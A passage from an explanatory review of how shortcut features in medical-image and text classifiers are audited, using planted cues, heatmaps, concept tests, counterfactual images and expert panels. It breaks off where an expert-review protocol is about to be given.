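| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-cue detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
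| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known-cue detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also gave it considerable weight when the model did not. Guided backpropagation detected the tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms. None reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look.

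Some of these false alarms may reflect a real but small effect. A normal model was trained without the tag, so the tag could disturb its output without changing the predicted class. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case, with coughs planted in an emotion classifier's training recordings. The explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. They also gave a cough some importance in a model trained on the original recordings, perhaps because those recordings contained very few coughs.

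The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not expose a shortcut when the auditor doesn't know the cue. Yet for three of the four methods, heatmaps from the spurious and normal models were only weakly similar. It is unclear whether the shortcut caused this difference, because the researchers do not report how much heatmaps vary between two normal models. The scenario is also pessimistic because it assumes that the auditor never looks at an image containing the cue. An auditor who sampled training images from the affected age group would see the tag repeatedly.

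TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it did not detect the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. They also tried to find concepts by segmenting images automatically, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

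The rankings of training images had a similar limitation. They estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if a given training image counted for more. For a test image with the tag, a spurious model's top-ranked training images more often had the tag. But an auditor has to start with a tagged image. A common quality check even made the spurious models look better, because more of their top-ranked images belonged to the same class as the test image.

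### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with the field. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

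| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only if they had been warned and had seen TCAV scores. Explanations still had some effect on unwarned participants, who rated the spurious model 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. Those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the normal model 4, but those who saw influential training images rated it 3, the same as the spurious model. The training images therefore seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

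### Information that people cannot see

People may fail to recognise a shortcut in an explanation even when the explanation contains evidence of it. To separate these problems, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a classifier. They worked with two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class. For each cue:

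1. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models, each with different starting weights.
2. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind, and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it.
3. They tested the classifier on new images and explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is guessing.

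| Planted cue | Heatmaps, dSprites | Influential images, dSprites | Concepts, dSprites | Heatmaps, 3dshapes | Influential images, 3dshapes | Concepts, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The classifier did better than chance in every case. On the 3dshapes dataset, it was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in these heatmaps.

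A simulation also showed a weakness in the earlier measures. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-cue detection, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The noise had an explainer divergence score of 0.512, which correctly indicated that it contained no useful information.

This is good evidence against the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't give auditors a way to find one. The classifier learned from dozens of models with the same planted cue, and an auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such examples. The classifier may also have picked up other effects of training on altered images, which don't necessarily reveal the shortcut.

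Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tried a comparison that requires only normal models as references. They trained 12 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, and four more with the number of the correct class printed on 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. For each network, they calculated an anomaly score:

anomaly score = mean distance from the reference models' heatmaps ÷ mean distance between the reference models' own heatmaps

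The researchers counted a network as detected if its average score over 50 random images from the standard test set was higher than that of every normal network. Integrated gradients detected all four networks, guided backpropagation two and Grad-CAM one. Some heatmaps can therefore reveal that a network is abnormal without an example of the cue, but this result doesn't show what is abnormal about the network. When the researchers used the scores to pick out images containing the printed number, integrated gradients reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.85 for three of the networks but 0.42 for the one trained with numbers on every image. Grad-CAM stayed close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.55.

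### The best method depends on the cue

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted a cue in chest X-rays labelled for an enlarged heart. The cue was a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge. Using only images where adding or removing the cue changed the prediction, they measured how many of the cue's pixels fell within the 10% of the image that the heatmap scored highest.

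SHAP did best among the methods that work on an existing network. It hides different combinations of image segments and estimates how much each segment contributes to the output. It was very good at finding the tag, which is small enough to fit inside a segment, but did poorly on the lines. Guided backpropagation highlighted the cue to a similar degree whether or not the model relied on it, much as Adebayo and colleagues had found. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on its own heatmaps, was the most balanced method. It was the only one to show the lines in a form people could interpret, but developers have to train it in place of their existing model, so it can't be used to audit that model.

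### Planted words

In text, a planted cue can consist of exact words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, one word determined the label. In the second, a word determined the label only when another special word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post of the same title about this research, give an example of the third case: "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". This review is labelled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". A review with only one of these words keeps its original label.

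Bastings and colleagues checked the shortcut in two ways. The models trained with it got at least 99.7% right on test texts whose labels depended only on the planted words. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them predicted the label. The researchers then measured the precision of each explanation method:

precision = planted words among the *k* highest-scoring words ÷ *k*

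Here *k* is the number of words in the shortcut. The table shows the average precision for the ordered pair in short film reviews. BERT is a pretrained transformer, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text word by word.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.31 | 0.83 |
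| LIME | 0.77 | 0.85 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The other methods begin with a list of gradients for each word, one for each number in the word's internal representation, and differ in how they turn the list into a single score. For BERT, taking the square root of the sum of squares gave a precision of at least 0.87 in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, while taking the mean never gave more than 0.46. Replacing the zero baseline of integrated gradients with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, raised the method's precision in the table from 0.31 to 0.71.

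A method that reliably found an easy shortcut could still do poorly on a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient × input found the single planted word every time in all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the context-dependent shortcut in long film reviews. A precision near 0.5 on a two-word shortcut can mean that a method regularly finds one word and misses the other. An auditor who ranked words by the gradient's length to explain the LSTM's predictions on online comments would have to read down to the 26th word, on average, to find both parts of the context-dependent shortcut.

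These figures cover only missed words. The researchers did not measure false alarms, meaning how often each method highlighted the planted words in a model that ignored them. The figures also come from a single training run per model. *UNMASK* includes a check for false alarms that takes little compute. It takes texts that contain a word but do not have the label associated with it, and measures how often the model still predicts that label. If the rate is significantly higher than when the word is absent, the word remains a suspected shortcut and the method goes on to test it with altered texts.

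### Training a model to produce plausible heatmaps

Some developers try to prevent shortcuts by training a model to produce heatmaps that highlight the right part of the image. This makes the heatmaps less useful for auditing, because a model can learn to produce the right heatmaps while still using the shortcut.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on images of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted a coloured patch, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image, which agreed with the clothing type in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then added an extra term to the loss:

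loss = classification loss + λ × extra term

The number λ sets the strength of the extra term. One approach used the term to penalise heatmaps that highlighted anything outside the clothing or didn't match its outline. Another used it to train the model to classify the clothing with the rest of the image removed.

Penalising the heatmaps increased the share of their total score on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers assigned the planted cues at random in the test images, average accuracy was at most 1.6 points higher than with ordinary training. Training on the clothing alone improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, because removing the surroundings also removed these cues. It worked less well for the colour cast, which also affected the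 clothing. The accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose λ using accuracy on the same randomised test images.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested reliance more directly, by comparing accuracy on images showing only the clothing with accuracy on images showing only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, while the heatmap penalties had smaller and less consistent effects. A plausible heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a model uses genuine features, especially if developers trained the model to produce it.

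A heatmap can also be faithful to the model without being plausible. The researchers replaced pixels in order of their heatmap scores to see whether the highest-scoring ones mattered most to the prediction. Models that relied on the patch could do well on this test because their heatmaps correctly highlighted it, so a high score does not guarantee that the model uses the right features. In one setting with a background shortcut, training on the clothing alone increased both accuracy and reliance on the clothing, yet the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods.

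### Do newer methods do better?

Cues with no clear outline remain difficult, as Delzer and Bender found with SpRAy. Sparse autoencoders seem to have a similar limitation. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise when the spurious features are simple, but often fail on data unlike the training set.

Some newer methods still depend on a well-chosen input. The method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) highlights the part of each training image that influenced a prediction, rather than only ranking the images. The researchers tested it by planting a patch in training images of dogs and adding the same patch to test images of ships. An auditor who doesn't know about the patch would have to find a ship image with the patch, perhaps among the model's mistakes.

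*Probing the Probes* (2025) qualifies TCAV's good results by showing that the linear classifiers used to define a concept can be highly accurate while relying on a feature that merely appears alongside it. A high TCAV score for "hospital tag" could therefore reflect the type of scanner if all the example images with tags came from one hospital. Adding the tag to otherwise identical images avoids this problem, but an auditor who collects examples from real data may not be able to do this.

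However, the conclusion that explanations are ineffective for unknown cues looks too broad. The audio method of Bolaños and colleagues identified most of the learned shortcuts without advance information about them. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a method that scores the importance of concepts in images, also gave encouraging results. Its developers trained a series of models, planting a coloured block in a larger share of the training images each time. The importance scores of real concepts fell along with accuracy on images without the block, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. This shows that the scores track reliance across a series of models, but not that an auditor could recognise a shortcut from a single model's scores.

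### Calibrating a method on planted cues

Since error rates depend on the cue, the model and the settings, an auditor should measure them on the data and architecture under audit. Denain and Steinhardt call this "counterauditing". A practical version has five steps:

1. Choose a cue that resembles the suspected one. A printed mark is a reasonable stand-in for a hospital tag, but a colour cast is better for differences between scanners.
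2. Plant the cue in one class at several rates, and train several models at each rate. Train normal models on the same images without the cue, and others with the cue spread equally across all classes. These last models have seen the cue but have no reason to use it, which helps to separate false alarms from reactions to something unfamiliar.
3. Use the spurious score to confirm which models rely on the cue.
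4. Run the explanation method with the settings planned for the audit. Ask someone who doesn't know the cue to judge the results in random order.
5. Record how many of the models with a shortcut the method detects, and how many of the normal models it wrongly flags.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. If 20 of every 100 models have a shortcut, a method that flags 80% of those 20 and 30% of the other 80 will flag 16 models correctly and 24 wrongly, so only 40% of its alarms are right. Of the 60 models it does not flag, four have a shortcut.

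If the method produces a numerical score, the normal models can also provide a threshold. For example, an auditor who has 19 normal models and flags a new model only when it scores higher than all of them will wrongly flag about one normal model in 20. This holds only if the normal models have the same architecture, training procedure and kind of data as the audited model.

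## Working with domain experts to name and judge features

A calibrated explanation method can flag a suspicious model, but someone still has to work out what the model responds to and whether that matters. Domain experts can help with both, because they have names for subtle differences and can judge whether a difference is medically or scientifically relevant. Most people comparing two photographs of a mole would notice that one is darker, while a dermatologist might also notice an atypical pigment network. People who helped collect the data may also know facts that no image contains, such as a clinic's habit of referring its sickest patients elsewhere. A language model can do some of the naming, as Fel and colleagues showed with chest X-rays, but it has no access to a referral policy that nobody wrote down.

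### Pairs of images that a classifier judges differently

A heatmap shows an expert where to look. A counterfactual image, which is a copy altered just enough to change the model's prediction, shows what would have to be different. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five skin-cancer classifiers. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* later published the audit, as the University of Washington's Allen School reports in *More than skin deep*, but the figures below come from the 2023 preprint. The classifiers were:

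- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier that uses the same training data
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps for the public
- SIIM-ISIC, a reduced copy of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition, with three networks instead of 90.

The task was to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They also measured accuracy on 282 photographs that none of the classifiers had trained on, and no classifier performed satisfactorily on these.

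To make the counterfactuals, they adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It trains two networks together. A generator alters images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. The generator receives an image *x* and a target *c* from 0 to 9, which stands for a tenth of the classifier's output range. If *f* is the classifier's output and *G* the generator, training aims for:

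*f*(*G*(*x*, *c*)) ≈ *c*/10 + 0.05

*G*(*G*(*x*, *c*′), *c*) ≈ *x*, when *c* is the target that matches the original image's score

Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a malignancy score of 0.32. With a target of 8, the generator should produce a similar lesion that scores about 0.85. Feeding that image back with a target of 3 should roughly restore the original. This second condition discourages unnecessary changes. DeGrave and colleagues gave it a weight of 3 in the loss, far below the 100 in the original method, because they wanted differences that people could see. The size of the visible changes therefore depends partly on this weight.

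They also corrected a flaw in the original method. Its discriminator compared an altered image with real images that had received the same prediction. If most images with a "malignant" prediction contained a ruler, the generator could learn to add rulers even if the classifier did not use them. The new discriminator compares altered images with all real images, so the generator no longer learns to add rulers for this reason. The dermatologists also compared a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each image. Any change that the generator made to every image, such as slight blurring, would appear in both versions, so it would not show up as a difference between them.

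These safeguards make irrelevant changes less likely, but the researchers could confirm only that all the changes in a pair together altered the prediction. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and kind of image, and each took between a week and a month on one graphics card. When they retrained a generator, the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant versions.

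### Blind annotation by two dermatologists

The researchers first discarded pairs in which both versions fell on the same side of the classifier's decision threshold. Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then rejected images with visible artefacts. A source image stayed in the study only if its counterfactuals passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Using the same images makes the classifiers easier to compare, but the sample excludes lesions that at least one generator could not alter convincingly.

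The dermatologists worked independently. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version it classified as malignant, and the images appeared in random order. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into a list that the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs, though they could still add free text. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

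The main result for each attribute was its frequency:

frequency = times the dermatologists recorded the attribute ÷ (number of pairs × 2 dermatologists)

The researchers calculated this separately for each direction. They called an attribute predominantly malignant if the dermatologists saw more of it in the malignant version at least twice as often as they saw more of it in the benign version, and predominantly benign if the reverse was true.

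| Attribute | How it affected the classifiers | Relevance to dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Established sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Mattered for DeepDerm and both apps on dermoscopic images | Established sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Established sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction varied by classifier | Possible sign of age or sun exposure |
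| Hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | Possible clue to body location |
| More visible skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Possible clue to body location, age or sun exposure |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction varied by classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on clinical images | Could reflect lighting, camera settings or skin tone |

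Darker lesion pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and appeared in most pairs. All five classifiers therefore responded to at least one feature that dermatologists use, but this does not show whether they used many such features. Many of the other attributes overlap in the image or cover all of it, so a heatmap would probably not have revealed them.

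The researchers also compared the dermatologists' choice of the more suspicious image with the classifier's, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges choose between two images at random, they agree half the time, so agreement on 80% of pairs would give a kappa of 0.6. For ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on, kappa was negative, meaning that the dermatologists agreed with it less often than expected by chance. Scanoma had the highest agreement, although other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier can evidently match experts' general impressions more closely without being better at diagnosis.

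The counterfactuals also helped explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant because of its dark pigment and atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It misclassified another harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a reason that is much harder to defend.

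### Changing the colour of 20,260 images

Naming an attribute doesn't prove that it affected the output, since several things may change in the same pair of images. Ideally, researchers would alter one attribute at a time, but they had no reliable way to add a pigment network, for example, without changing anything else. Colour was easier to isolate, so DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by fixed amounts and measured how each classifier's output changed.

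The results matched the direction of the dermatologists' observations. For pinker images, DeepDerm's predictions were more benign and Scanoma's were more malignant. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is strong evidence that colour balance matters, because the colour shift resembles the adjustments that digital cameras make automatically. The other attributes were not tested in an equivalent way.

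The same experiment illustrates why counting how often experts note an attribute does not measure its effect on a classifier. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, yet the colour shift affected DeepDerm most. The count also depends on how many images an attribute could apply to and which changes the generator makes most easily. It depends too on how visible the changes are, so dermatologists may miss a subtle one that greatly affects a classifier.

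Darker surrounding skin raises a more serious problem of interpretation. Dermatologists noted it most often for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on light skin. The generator can mix changes in skin tone with changes in lighting, so the counterfactuals can't show which one the classifier responds to. It may treat dark skin itself as a sign of cancer. Even if it responds only to lighting, patients with dark skin could fare worse, because manufacturers often design cameras to reproduce light skin accurately. Photographs of the same people under different lighting would help separate the effects of skin tone and lighting.

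An explanation of where a cue came from also needs checking. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma in clinical photographs, but not why hair more often pushed predictions towards benign in dermoscopic images. Counting how often hair appears with each diagnosis in the training data would test an explanation of either result.

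### StylEx and a panel that included social scientists

Each pair in the dermatology audit could differ in several ways at once. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a method called StylEx to change one attribute at a time. Its generator describes an image with thousands of numbers, called style coordinates, each of which tends to control one visual property. Its training loss has three parts:

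loss = realism loss + 0.1 × reconstruction loss + 0.1 × classifier loss

The reconstruction loss penalises visible differences between the original and the generated copy. The classifier loss penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the two images, so the generator has to reproduce even faint details that the classifier uses.

To find influential attributes, the researchers raised and lowered each coordinate by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. They kept the coordinates that shifted the classifier's output in a consistent direction, by more than 0.15, in roughly 10% of images from both classes or 20% from one class. Four standard deviations is a large change, so an attribute that passes this test may matter less across its ordinary range.

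Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight tasks:

- From photographs of the outside of the eye, predicting cataracts, low haemoglobin and high blood sugar.
- From photographs of the retina, predicting smoking, high blood pressure and sex.
- From chest X-rays, predicting abnormality and race.

They aimed for classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, to ensure that the images contained a useful signal. Four classifiers fell short, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.79.

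The automatic search found 42 attributes, but the panels had time to discuss only 15. One expert in each field selected these for being clear, distinct from one another and physiologically plausible. Selecting for plausibility is risky in an audit, because it could exclude the strangest shortcuts.

Each panel had seven or eight members: one or two doctors, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists with expertise in social factors, and a specialist in how people interact with technology. A doctor described each attribute first. The social scientists, who could see the doctor's notes, then added their interpretations, and the whole panel reviewed the notes and the literature before discussing them. A later summary of the work, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024), lists four possible judgements: a known association, one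 known in the literature that could need further statistical study, a new association, and one very likely to involve confounding or other bias. Confounding means that a third factor, such as sex, affects both the attribute and the label.

| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoking | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
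| High blood pressure | Narrower arteries in the retina | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly new |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably confounded by sex |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker, overexposed image | Probably linked to bedside X-rays of sicker patients |
| Black race | Lower collarbones | Probably linked to how staff took the X-ray |

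The familiar signs serve as positive controls, since a method that missed the spokes of a cataract would not be credible. The eyelid finding is more tentative. The panel suggested that pale margins might reflect disease of the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes, but the study did not test this mechanism. The blood-sugar classifier was also the weakest of the eight, with an AUC of 0.70.

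In the eyeliner example, people with different backgrounds refined the interpretation. The engineers described the attribute as eye makeup. A doctor pointed out that women wear more makeup and also have lower haemoglobin on average. The classifier also predicted sex, and adding eyeliner made "female" more likely. The wider panel noticed that the generator was specifically changing black eyeliner, and asked whether the association would hold for people with darker skin or with other colours of eyeliner.

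In another case, knowledge of the dataset mattered more than medical knowledge. A pale ring around the cornea, called corneal arcus, becomes more common with age. Before learning how the classifier used the ring, the medical experts expected a thicker ring to indicate higher blood sugar, because diabetes control tends to worsen over time. But the classifier associated a thicker ring with lower blood sugar. Researchers who had worked with the data helped find a likely reason. The photographs came from a diabetic eye-screening programme that referred patients with serious eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this explanation.

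The panel's expectation about collarbones was wrong for a similar reason. Collarbones usually appear higher in bedside X-rays. Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates in the US, so the panel expected them to have more bedside X-rays. But in this dataset, bedside views made up 75.9% of White patients' images and 68.9% of Black patients' images. This difference of seven percentage points explains the direction of the effect, but it is too small to explain most of the race classifier's performance (an AUC of 0.96).

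StylEx works best on standardised images. Lang and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly on ordinary skin photographs, where the background, lighting and camera angle vary. The experts also could not interpret some attributes, even after watching them change in an animation.

### Features that experts don't know or can't see

Experts have no list of known signs to consult when a model performs a task that they can't do themselves, such as predicting sex from a photograph of the retina. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a classifier that achieved an AUC of 0.93 on this task, although clinicians knew of no clear difference between male and female retinas. Its accuracy was 86.5% on photographs from the same source as its training data and 78.6% on 252 photographs from another centre.

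Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, treated a similar classifier's explanations as a source of hypotheses and tested these on separate data:

1. They trained a network on 4,746 retinal photographs, excluding diseased eyes so that it could not use differences in how often men and women have eye diseases.
2. They studied its explanations and listed possible differences in the blood vessels and the optic disc. A conference abstract, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, puts the number at 14.
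3. They measured these features in 100 new photographs and kept the nine that differed significantly between men and women.
4. They tested the nine again in another 400 photographs, and five held up.

Using two separate sets guards against the false discoveries that come from testing many hypotheses. At a significance threshold of 0.05, testing 14 false hypotheses would produce 0.7 false positives on average. A second test on new patients removes most of these. An earlier study tested about 40 retinal measurements on one dataset without correcting for multiple testing.

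In the verified results, men's retinas were darker around the optic disc and had more vessel branches, more branching points, greater total vessel length, and more vessel area in one quadrant. At least three of these five findings describe the same network of vessels, so they are not independent. The differences were small, from 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow normal distributions with equal spread, a difference of *d* standard deviations gives an AUC of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so each feature alone would have an AUC of only about 0.55 to 0.58.

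The verification step shows that the features differ between men and women, but not that the network uses them. The network may rely on a stronger feature that nobody has named. The other retinal classifier was less accurate when patients had disease of the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. This suggests that it used the fovea, which none of the five verified features describes.

People could nevertheless learn to see the new features. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues report that 26 ophthalmologists initially did no better than chance, or than 31 non-experts, at recognising sex from retinal photographs. After training on the features, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations. The differences had therefore been visible, but the ophthalmologists had not known what to look for.

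Race in medical scans is a harder case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on data from other hospitals. The networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists perform at chance when predicting race from scans, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop on Medical Image De-identification*.

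The researchers tested many possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing information about bone density from chest X-rays left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole image. They even worked on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out any anatomy. An expert can't name a feature in such an image, so counterfactual images and expert annotation may not be enough to audit a model for this cue.

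Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the networks were not using proxies for race. Their tests make the obvious candidates unlikely as full explanations but can't rule out unmeasured factors. Gichoya's team also acknowledges that several features together could be partly responsible. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) reach a different conclusion for heart ultrasound in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They used more than 530,000 videos from two healthcare systems to study how confounding variables affect predictions of age, sex and race. Both conclusions may be right for their own data, because ultrasound videos and X-rays contain different information.

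### Is an unfamiliar feature spurious?

When experts don't recognise a predictive feature, they can dismiss it as an accident of data collection or investigate it as a possible discovery. They have reason to be suspicious, because cameras, clinics and patient selection leave many traces in medical data, and a doctor can't easily notice when an unfamiliar feature has misled a model. DeGrave and colleagues could not find the background-skin attributes among the signs that dermatologists commonly use, and they considered the dependence on lighting almost certainly undesirable.

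The argument for investigating unfamiliar features is that medical knowledge is incomplete. Rejecting them all would have ruled out the vessel differences that Delavari and colleagues verified. Rejecting a feature that reflects the disease could also make a model worse.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a feature stays predictive in new hospitals, whether it is connected to the disease, and whether its mechanism is known. A feature may keep its predictive value in new hospitals without being connected to the disease, so success on external data is not enough to call it genuine. Race, for example, remained detectable at other hospitals, but this doesn't make it a sign of pneumonia. A feature with no known mechanism may still be genuine, since the mechanism may be undiscovered.

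It helps to ask whether the feature would change if the patient's condition did. If a patient recovered from anaemia, the small blood vessels on the surface of her eye would become more visible, but her eyeliner would stay the same. This test works for signs of disease but not for risk factors, which doctors also use. Brown spots can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but treating a melanoma would not remove them.

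The dermatology results give some reason to doubt that the classifiers used brown spots in this way. If they had all learned to treat the spots as evidence of sun damage, the spots should have pushed every prediction towards malignant, but the direction varied. The spots also become more common with age, as do some harmless growths, so each classifier may have learned whichever association was stronger in its own training data.

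Even a medically sound feature may be unsuitable for a particular task. For example, bone density may differ on average between racial groups, but Lang and colleagues' panel warned against assuming a biological cause, because nutrition and environment also affect bones. Gichoya and colleagues argue that the main issue is that a diagnostic model could use information about race without anyone noticing, rather than the ability to recognise race itself.

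An unfamiliar feature should therefore remain "undecided" until someone has tested it. A useful test of the eyeliner attribute would be whether it still predicts low haemoglobin among women of similar age. If the association disappears, sex and age explain it. If it persists, there must be another explanation, which could still be social rather than medical. The same approach could help with the pale eyelid margins, using patients matched for age, sex and makeup.

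### How explanations can mislead experts

Experts can find a convincing reason for almost any association, including one that is not there. In the corneal-arcus case, the medical experts had a reasonable explanation for the opposite of the real result, and they discovered the mistake only because they had predicted the direction before seeing it. If someone had shown them the wrong direction, they might well have accepted it as a known sign of poor diabetes control.

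Heatmaps create a similar risk. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that they can lead people to overestimate a model through confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. A pathologist who sees a highlighted tumour may assume that the model recognised the tumour's cells, when it could have used the stain's colour in the same place.

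The paper proposes counterfactual images made by a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. These images can show what changed. But in a study of retinal images, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish such counterfactuals from real scans, so an expert may be unable to tell when the generator has added a realistic detail that the classifier doesn't use.

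Explanations can also help experts. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy*, six ophthalmologists graded images without AI, then with a model's prediction and confidence, and then with up to 12 boxes added to mark the evidence for the prediction. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. But three of the six ophthalmologists co-authored the paper, and an average improvement could hide cases in which a convincing explanation led someone to accept a wrong answer.

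Instructions can influence people's judgements too. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, a warning about spurious cues led some groups to rate even the normal model lower, so auditors should give all experts the same instructions. These studies suggest that experts can be misled, but they don't establish how often.

### A protocol for expert review

The following procedure combines safeguards from these studies with control pairs, which measure how often experts report differences that don't matter to the model:

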